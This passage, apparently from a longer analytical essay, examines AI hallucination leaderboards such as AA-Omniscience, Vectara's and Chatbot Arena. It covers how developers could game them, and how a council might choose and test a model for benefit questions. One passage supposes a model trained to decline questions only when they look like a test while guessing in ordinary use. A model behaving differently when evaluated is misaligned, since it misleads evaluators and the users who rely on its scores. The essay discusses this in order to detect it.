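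| GPT-5 | 56% | 13% | 31% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 5% | 64% | −34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro wins easily whether or not wrong answers lose a point. Among the cheaper models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores almost twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on accuracy, but far lower when wrong answers lose a point. Most benchmarks use accuracy, so the choice isn't evidence of favouritism, and Google publishes the figures readers need to recalculate the scores. Still, ranking by accuracy does benefit Google, because its models seldom abstain.

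Gemini 3 Pro also stays first if any one of the four tests is left out of the average, but GPT-5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro for second place in three of the four cases. Artificial Analysis, which had no model of its own to promote, also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on AA-Omniscience at around that time, so the model's lead on closed-book questions was almost certainly real.

### Why hard tests get attention

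Rankers also compete for attention, and a table in which the best model fails a third of the time attracts more of it than one in which every model scores 99%. This gives rankers a reason to prefer hard questions, whatever they sell.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and both answer 900 easy ones correctly. On the other 100, the stronger model gets 60 right and the weaker one 40. Their accuracies are 96% and 94%. If the ranker drops the easy questions, the accuracies become 60% and 40%, although neither model has changed. The order is also no more certain than before, because the easy questions did not separate the two models.

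Replacing the 900 easy questions with hard ones, by contrast, provides more evidence about which model is better, which is a good reason to renew a test. Vectara said models had begun to cluster at the top of its old leaderboard, which made them hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions and added new ones in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

Hard tests therefore needn't distort the order of the models, but their scores are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. Google DeepMind reported that every model scored below 70% on FACTS, leaving "considerable headroom". Part of that headroom exists because Google kept only the closed-book questions that five other models had failed.

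### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over a commercial ranking concerns Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project and is now a company valued at $1.7 billion. Its users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores that account for which opponents each model beat. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

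*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the top scorer was usually lucky. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give two quite different figures for it. Arena published a reply in which its operators estimate a much smaller gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, each estimate implies a different amount of variation between versions.

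| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain from choosing the best | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 points | 27 points |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 points | 5 points |

Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the variation in their simulation arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, and their own real experiment points to a figure closer to Arena's. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance, as Arena says. With that much variation, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average.

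Arena adds that this luck fades as new votes come in after a model's release. It promised to label scores "provisional" until a model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that Arena's users really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena thinks it is good that developers can find their best model this way. Singh and colleagues object that a version can please Arena's voters without being better at anything else.

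Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. Arena replies that open models account for 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings the total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

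Singh and colleagues aren't neutral either. Many of them work at Cohere, which develops language models and had entered several in Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. Arena says that all developers could test private versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

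The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public response missed the main point. He argued that if Arena lets companies test dozens of models and show only the best score, it encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about the other models.

In the clearest case of distortion, the version of Llama 4 that Meta had ranked was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version and changed its rules. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider that had tested 27 private versions made one of them public, and it ranked second.

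### What carries over to automatically graded tests

AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard avoid some of Arena's problems. Each gives every model the same questions or articles, so a model can't benefit from weak opponents or from appearing more often. There are also no voters to reward a friendly tone.

Private testing could still distort the ranking. If Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience as part of its private service, a developer could test many versions and release the one with the best score. Luck alone would help less than on Arena. Based on the published variation between runs, the best of 27 identical versions would gain at most about 1.4 points, and Artificial Analysis could remove that gain by testing the released model again. But a version whose knowledge gaps happened to fall outside the 3,000 questions would keep its advantage, because a retest would use the same questions,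 while Arena collects new votes.

A special version for testers, as in the Llama 4 case, is also possible, which is why the anonymous accounts matter.

Training on similar questions is probably the greater risk. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions graded by another model. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that this result is not evidence about its own ranking, which uses human votes. But because ArenaHard is graded automatically, the result is, if anything, more relevant to hallucination rankings than to Arena's.

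Vectara's leaderboard has a similar weakness, because anyone can download its free detector. A developer could have a model write several summaries of each article, keep the one the detector scores highest, and train the model on those. The model would learn to write more faithful summaries, but it could also learn to make errors that the detector misses. It would then rank much higher on Vectara's leaderboard than it would if human readers judged its summaries. The paid detector reduces this risk to the extent that it catches errors the free one misses.

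### How a rank becomes an advertisement

Developers have a reason to try this, because a good rank helps them sell. Intel used Vectara's older leaderboard to promote Neural Chat 7B, a small model it had adapted from one by Mistral. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* says the model had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 2.8%, "even lower than GPT4" at 3%. It adds that GPT-4 was thought to be more than 200 times as large.

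On a test of about 1,000 documents, the difference between 2.8% and 3% is about two summaries. Each rate has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the comparison didn't establish that the small model beat GPT-4. It showed at most that the small model was about as faithful as GPT-4 on short texts, which would still have been impressive.

The article, which Vectara first published on its own website, describes the two companies as partners. On Intel's endorsements page, *Vectara*, Vectara co-founder Amin Ahmad praises the model's result and names Intel among the companies that use Vectara's detector. An Intel webinar page promotes the detector and repeats the narrower claim that the model had the lowest rate for its size. Intel thus got an endorsement of its model in exchange for lending a well-known name to Vectara's detector.

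Nothing suggests that Vectara changed the score, but the arrangement gives both companies a reason not to emphasize that the gap was only two summaries. Intel's article presented a winner without a margin of error. Artificial Analysis has the same incentive when it offers launch support, because a developer launching a model wants a result it can advertise.

### Training a model to decline

Developers may also train for a ranking in a way that lowers hallucination rates without making a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience questions are recognisable because they require a short, exact answer on a specialised subject and come with instructions, published in 2025, that invite the model to admit ignorance. A developer could write thousands of similar questions and reward the model for declining to answer them.

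Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. The table compares two ways to retrain it.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Error share of answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 44% | 10 |
| Declines half of its answers at random | 25 | 20 | 55 | 27% | 44% | 5 |
| Declines mostly its wrong answers | 45 | 15 | 40 | 27% | 25% | 30 |

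Both retrained models cut the hallucination rate from 80% to 27%, but only one learned which questions it is likely to get wrong. The other declines at random, so it is as likely as before to be wrong when it answers. The net score distinguishes the two here because random declining moves any score towards zero, which lowers the score of a model with more right answers than wrong ones. If a model is usually wrong, declining at random raises its score.

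The net score would also fail to detect a subtler kind of training. A model might learn to decline the right questions, but only when they look like a test. It would rank well but guess when an office worker asked the same thing in passing. A ranker could check for this by rewriting its questions as ordinary requests, without the invitation to abstain, and seeing whether the model still declined the same ones.

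Results from the 2026 models are some evidence against the idea that models reduce wrong answers by declining questions at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3 Pro, but only about one fewer right answer. If it had avoided that many errors by declining at random, it would have lost about 23 right answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5, which would be unexpected if Anthropic were training mainly to lower that rate. Fable 5.2 then ranked first by net score with a hallucination rate of 57%.

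Some tiny models, such as LFM3-1.7B, have very low hallucination rates, apparently because they tend to decline questions whether or not they know the answer. We can't tell from these rates whether the developers trained the models with a ranking in mind.

The evidence is weaker for abstention that depends on how a question looks. Gemini 3.6 Flash made errors on Jung and Gonen's invented terms far more often when asked what a term meant than when asked whether it existed. A 2026 model's caution can therefore depend heavily on wording, but this doesn't show that Google trained the model for a test.

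Caution among 2025 models was at least consistent across tests by different groups. On the closed-book part of FACTS, GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45%. Both had also declined about half of the requests in KGHaluBench, which didn't invite abstention. That suggests a general tendency to decline rather than a response to one ranking. GPT-5 mini declined only 23% of the FACTS questions when it could search the web, so this tendency was related to the information it could find.

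Training prompted by a ranking can also do some good. Hill-Smith says one aim of AA-Omniscience is to change developers' incentives, and Kalai and colleagues want better scoring to do the same. Training aimed at AA-Omniscience could carry over to other questions, as Li and Gu's training on a single mathematics problem did. However, Hill-Smith warns that scores on a popular test can improve without models getting correspondingly better at what users need, and he sees no remedy except to keep building new tests.

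### Published questions and private ones

Contamination is the most direct way to raise a score. It particularly affects closed-book tests, because a model that has memorised the answers looks exactly like one that knows the subject. For this reason, Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000 questions and dropped all 600 from version 1.1.

A model that had memorised the answers to those 600 questions could have gained enough to win. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original test with a net score of 44, about a point ahead of Fable 5.1. A model that scored 44 and then learned every published answer would have risen to almost 50 (nine-tenths of 44, plus 10). There is no evidence that either model did this, but the possibility was a good reason to retire the questions.

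In version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions matched closely, with a correlation of 0.991. But Artificial Analysis made that comparison at launch, in October 2026, before developers had time to train on the newly published questions. It is a baseline for later comparisons and can't rule out that later models were trained on those questions, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November and now leads the table.

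The baseline will help catch large-scale memorisation. Suppose a tenth of the 3,000 questions are public, as in the original test. If Fable 5.2 had memorised all the public questions, it would score 100 on them and perhaps 67 on the rest. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the 33-point gap would be obvious. A model that gained only 8 points on the public questions from memorisation might go undetected, but its total score would rise by less than one point.

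FACTS is more exposed to memorisation because its score is a simple average of results on the public and private sets. If Gemini 3 Pro had memorised every answer in the public half of the closed-book test, its accuracy on the whole test could have risen from 76% to about 88%. Publishing separate scores for the two halves would make memorisation much easier to spot.

Comparing a model's results on public and private questions can't detect a leak if both sets have leaked. To test a commercial model, a ranker normally has to send every question, public or private, to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues point out that developers that run their own models on Arena can collect all the prompts sent to them. A developer could do the same with AA-Omniscience, look up the answers and train on them. The developer's terms of service might forbid this, but an outsider couldn't check whether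 it complied. Anonymous accounts make the questions harder to spot in ordinary traffic, though a batch of 3,000 short exam questions with the same instructions would be easy to recognise.

Readers also have to trust a ranker that keeps its questions secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides some or all of its testing process, which includes both Artificial Analysis and Vectara. Artificial Analysis could reduce this need for trust by publishing each set of questions, with the models' answers and grades, when it retires the set. Outsiders could then check the marking, and nobody could use the retired questions to raise a current score.

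### Opportunity and proof

The evidence shows many opportunities to distort hallucination rankings, but no case of a ranker favouring a customer or of a developer tampering with a test. Google's first place holds under several changes to its scoring and agrees with an outside test. Vectara's known errors mostly made the models look better than they were, the opposite of what one would expect from its sales interest.

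No case of favouritism has been proven against Artificial Analysis, Vectara or Google, but that is weaker evidence of fairness for the first two than for Google. Google publishes half of its questions and enough figures for readers to recalculate the results. Detecting a small favour by Artificial Analysis or Vectara would require customer lists, private questions and stored responses that outsiders don't have. Arena's problems came to light partly because it had released a lot of data and a company with a grievance had the means to study it.

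It is also reasonable to suspect developers after Llama 4, when a large company entered a version of its model made to please the judges. A distortion of that size would probably show up in a comparison between hallucination rankings, while one of a point or two would not. Commercial pressure is therefore unlikely to explain the wide gaps in the tables, but nobody outside the companies can rule it out as a reason one of two nearly equal models came first.

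## Whether a good rank is evidence that a model can be trusted

Suppose a city council wants an AI assistant to help staff answer residents' questions about housing benefit. An official sees Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the AA-Omniscience table and concludes that staff can trust it. That conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The score is sound, so the model really did better than its rivals on this test.
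2. A model that does well on the test will also do well in the benefits office.
3. The model that Artificial Analysis tested is the product the council will buy.
4. A low rate of hallucination is what the staff need in order to trust it.

A conclusion that depends on four premises can be doubtful even if each premise is fairly safe. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only about 66%.

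### A sound order and a shakier number

The first premise is safe to accept when two models' scores are far apart. Faulty answer keys, grading mistakes and chance can move a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) by a few points, but not by the 19 points that separate Fable 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5.

The hallucination rates are less dependable than the order. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Google's Argon on the original questions. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Argon at 4% on the revised questions. (Argon's October figure, mentioned earlier, therefore came from the revised version, 1.1.) The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell only from 51% to 50%.

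Artificial Analysis doesn't explain Argon's fall. Corrected answer keys might explain it, because a model that seldom guesses has few wrong marks, and faulty keys can cause a large share of them. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%. But if faulty keys had caused five wrong marks per hundred questions, correcting them should have cut GPT-6 Astra's rate to about 44%, unless the new questions pushed it back up. Google could also have changed Argon between the tests, since it had released the model only to selected users in September.

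Whatever the cause, Argon had the lowest rate among the leading models both times. An official could rely on the finding that Argon guesses less than the others, but not on either percentage.

### From exam questions to office questions

AA-Omniscience tests short answers given from memory, in English. The council's assistant would search the council's documents and write whole paragraphs, some in other languages. A more ambitious version might work as an agent and fill in forms.

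The questions also tend to be about older facts. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each original question first became public, and fewer than 2% of the answers dated from 2025, the year the test came out. Older facts are suitable for testing settled professional knowledge, but a benefits office also needs a model to know the current year's rules.

Memory arguably matters even when a model can search, because the model has to know what to search for. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence". Google DeepMind (2025) reported FACTS results that fit this argument. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions and 55% fewer on questions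 that needed a search. However, a newer model that was better at everything would produce the same pattern.

Working from documents seems to be a more distinct skill, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's first place on Vectara's leaderboard suggests. If the council's assistant is always given the right document, Vectara's test matches its task more closely.

A model's rank also varies by subject. No model led every domain at launch, and Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. The council could look up the results for law, but the current Artificial Analysis chart colours each domain from red for the lowest score to green for the highest. A green square therefore marks the best available model in law, which may still not be good enough.

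A model's rank may also depend on how hard the questions are. Artificial Analysis removes questions that most models can answer, but many of an office's questions may be that easy. If model A got 12% of hard questions and 0.5% of easy ones wrong, and model B got 4% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones wrong, A would look three times as bad on a hard test. But in an office where 90% of the questions are easy, A would be wrong 1.65% of the time and B 2.2%. There is no particular reason to expect such a reversal, but a test without easy questions can't rule it out.

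A high rank for general ability is even weaker evidence that a model can be trusted. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its Intelligence Index, so the difference between Argon's 4% and Claude Opus 5.5's 50% changes the score by only 2.3 points out of 100. When the current Index came out in October, Opus 5.5 led it with 58 and Argon had 50. Jackson and colleagues had already found in 2025 that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Index but badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

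### What people found when they tested products

Studies of finished products make the second premise easier to judge. In an early one, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 for comparison. The legal tools searched legal databases before answering. People read each reply and counted it as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

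Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%. The tests date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but two of the comparisons remain useful. Thomson Reuters' two products differed by a factor of two, which a ranking of models would not have shown. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law had about the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Practical Law answered only about a fifth accurately and gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. When incomplete answers are excluded, about one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers was a hallucination, compared with nearly half of Practical Law's.

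The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

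Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, which the EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 35%. Two months before the study came out, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, 1.3%. The comparison is loose, because the Gemini assistant is a whole product and Vectara tested only a model. But it shows that a buyer can learn little about citations from a summarising test. Vectara supplies the article, so the model doesn't have to find or credit a source.

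The broadcasters have an interest in the result because the assistants compete with them for audiences. They also judged answers about their own field, where they may be stricter than ordinary readers. However, they reported an improvement that didn't help their case. Responses with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in the BBC's part of the new EBU and BBC results.

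The products have changed since then, but the figures are still being quoted. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the 45% and 31% in an account of an EBU event that July. It also reports that 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

Studies from 2026 point to problems that are harder to count. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concerns chatbots' confidence and, as its title suggests, answers that change from one day to the next. A ranker that asks each question once, as Artificial Analysis does,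 can get a stable average over thousands of questions even if many individual answers change, so a user of a highly ranked model could still get a wrong answer one day to a question it answers correctly the next.

A direct test of the second premise would compare products' ranks on a hallucination benchmark with their error rates in use. Neither the Stanford group nor the broadcasters did this, and four news assistants would have been too few, since two unrelated rankings of four products match exactly one time in 24. With ten products, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Until someone publishes such a study, the second premise depends on how closely the benchmark resembles the product's actual use.

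### The tested model and the purchased product

Claude Fable 5.2 is listed first in the AA-Omniscience table when run at maximum effort, with other Claude models answering some of the questions that its safety filter flags. Few offices would run it this way, because it is slow and expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, this version takes nearly four minutes to produce the first word of an answer, too long for a clerk with a resident on the phone. It also costs $26.54 for an average task in the Intelligence Index, the most of the 73 models in its comparison group. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76 on the same measure in October. A question about housing benefit would cost much less than these long tasks, but the council would probably still choose a lower setting or a cheaper model.

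A ranking can also come out before the product does. Artificial Analysis published Carbon's scores on October 28, when only selected users had access. According to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026), Google released the model to the public on November 10 through the Gemini app, its search engine, a coding tool, a business service and a developer interface. It also offered a separate cybersecurity version with fewer restrictions. The search tools, instructions and filters may differ between these products, so the same model could behave differently in each.

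Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. In November it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) says the new model was more likely to leave out key facts. A council that accepts every update automatically could lose the behaviour it chose the model for. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version, though suppliers eventually retire old versions.

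### Mistakes that a hallucination score leaves out

Even a perfect hallucination score wouldn't make an assistant trustworthy for every job. In the EBU and BBC study, 45% of responses had a significant issue, but 20% had a major accuracy problem. If the journalists counted every major accuracy problem as a significant issue, removing those problems would still have left at least 25% of responses with a significant issue.

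The council has similar worries. A reply might state the income limit correctly but leave out the deadline for applying, and the resident would lose the money even though everything in the reply was true. It might quote the right rule without citing the source, so the clerk can't check it. It might answer a frightened tenant's exact question but miss that the tenant was about to be evicted, which an experienced clerk would have noticed. AA-Omniscience can't detect any of these failures because models are instructed to give only the answer.

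Hallucination matters more in some jobs than in others. Someone who uses a model to suggest titles for a leaflet can ignore it, but it may be the most important property for a clerk who reads out an amount of money from a model's answer, because a false figure looks just like a true one.

### What an error costs

A buyer that knows how much an error costs can replace the net score's one-point penalty with its own by scoring each model as

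right answers − *k* × wrong answers,

where *k* is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The first table uses figures from the end of 2025, per hundred questions.

| Late 2025 | Right | Wrong | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | **12** | −30 | −71 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 5 | −25 | −56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | −6 | −28 | −50 |
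| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

Among the three real models, Gemini 3 Pro leads when *k* is 1, Claude 4.1 Opus narrowly leads when it is 2, and Claude 4.5 Haiku leads when it is 3. These leads have limited practical value, because a model that declined every question would beat all three once an error counted for more than about 1.3 times as much as a right answer. A careful buyer in 2025 therefore had no good choice for questions this hard if the model had to answer without documents or search.

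The situation is very different now. The next table gives figures from the revised test for October to December 2026. Artificial Analysis reports the accuracy of Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon directly, and the figures for Opus 5.5 are calculated from its net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50%.

| Late 2026 | Right | Wrong | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
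| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | **67** | 43 | 19 | −41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.6 | 53 | **44** | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 42 | **38** | **27** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −21 | −108 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best model when an error does about as much harm as a right answer does good. When an error does three times as much harm, Fable 5.2 and Carbon are too close to separate, given the rounding in the published figures, and from about four times, Argon is best. Declining every question is better than using Argon only when an error does more than about 23 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A year earlier, that limit was 1.3 times, on a set of questions that was probably easier, so the best models have become useful for much more sensitive work.

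Artificial Analysis doesn't give the accuracy of two other models in the same reports, but its other figures allow some comparison. Carbon at medium effort has a hallucination rate as low as Argon's. If it also gets more than 48% of the questions right, it beats Argon at every value of *k*. GPT-6.2 Astra can't beat Fable 5.2 at any value. It ranks below Fable 5.2 on accuracy, where three Fable settings score 77% or more, and its hallucination rate is 59%, so it must get at least about 13% of the questions wrong. Fable 5.2 gets fewer wrong and more right.

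The value of *k* depends on the subject and on how people use the answers. Suppose a council clerk takes ten minutes to look up a rule, and a wrong answer given to a resident takes 100 minutes to sort out later. If clerks pass on answers without checking them, *k* is 10. At the rates in the table, Argon would save them about 270 minutes per hundred questions, while Fable 5.2 would add about 410 minutes of work.

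If the clerks spend two minutes checking each answer, a right answer saves eight minutes and a wrong one that they catch wastes two. If they catch every error, Fable 5.2 saves about 610 minutes per hundred questions and Argon about 380, so the order reverses. But if they miss one error in four, Fable 5.2 saves about 310 minutes and Argon about 330. The better choice therefore depends on how well tired clerks check plausible answers, which no public ranking measures.

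### What official bodies ask for

The benefits office is a public body, so it may also have to follow rules about accuracy. Three official uses of accuracy measures are often relevant, and their requirements differ.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, in its online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. The entry helps organisations find the tool but doesn't set a score that a model has to reach. A supplier who cites it as official approval of the leaderboard overstates its meaning.

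Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that their systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" for their purpose and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a percentage for hallucination or name any ranking, but it requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks.

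Under the Act, a system that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits counts as high-risk, while a tool that only helps clerks find the rules might not. The provider of an eligibility system would find it hard to meet Article 15 with an AA-Omniscience score, because that article covers the whole system in its intended use. The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as benefits and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A buyer should therefore confirm which date applies to its system before relying on the supplier's declaration.

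A US executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write the principles into contracts, collect documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance sets no maximum hallucination rate.

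The order's wording about uncertainty concerns questions on which the evidence itself is incomplete or contradictory, while every AA-Omniscience question has a settled answer. A model could be very good at admitting gaps in its own knowledge and still present a contested historical claim as fact. The questions with no known answer in AbstentionBench are closer to the kind the order covers.

In all three cases, the buyer can include a ranking in a purchasing file as background evidence, but someone still has to show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

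### A shortlist and a test of one's own

Public rankings are a practical place to start when choosing a model. Artificial Analysis lists 734 models, and a council that tested each on 430 questions would have to mark more than 300,000 answers. Using a ranking to narrow the field to three or four candidates saves nearly all of that work, even if their order isn't exactly right. For a low-stakes use, or a small office that can't run a test, a high rank is much better evidence than the supplier's brochure.

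A council would do better to draw its shortlist from a test that resembles its own work than to take the top three rows of AA-Omniscience, which are three settings of one model. Artificial Analysis runs a test called τ³-Banking, in which a customer-support agent has to search a bank's large, untidy collection of documents and then resolve the customer's problem. That is much closer to the work of a benefits office than answering questions from memory is. Adding a strong model from a faithfulness ranking such as Vectara's, and a cheap model, to the shortlist would reduce the risk of leaving out the best candidate.

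The council can then test the shortlisted models on questions that residents have really asked. The number of questions depends on how small a difference it needs to detect. With error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of questions per model is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists.

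| Error rates to tell apart | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |

Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one is a reasonable aim, because the higher rate would mislead twice as many residents. Testing two models this precisely would produce 860 answers, which would take a clerk about 72 hours to mark at five minutes each. Two weeks' work is a lot for a tool that writes leaflets, but not for a system that tells people whether they can pay their rent.

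Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number needed. If the better model fails only on questions that the worse one also fails on, about 155 questions are enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. If their errors are unrelated, the council still needs about 430. It can't know in advance how much the errors overlap, but it can estimate this by marking the first 155 answers from each model and counting how often only one model was wrong. It should then set the full number of questions before checking which model is ahead, because stopping as soon as one seems ahead makes it more likely to mistake a lucky lead for a real difference.

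Someone who knows the benefit rules should mark the answers without seeing which model wrote them, and should record omissions and needless refusals as well as false statements. The questions should include some that the council's documents don't answer, in about the same proportion as in residents' real questions. The test should use the finished product, with its search tool and instructions, at the setting the council will pay for.

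A model that makes no errors on a test may still make errors in use. If it makes none in *n* answers, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. After 300 correct answers, the true rate could still be 1%, and an office that handles 50,000 questions a year would then get 500 wrong answers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. If even one error in a thousand is too many, a test of practical size can't justify skipping human review.

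Testing also has to continue after the purchase, because the supplier may change the model and the council will change its rules. A clerk who reads 25 randomly chosen replies a week will have read 300 in twelve weeks. At an error rate of 5%, the clerk should find about 15 errors. If an update doubled the rate, the clerk should find about 30, which is too many to attribute to chance.
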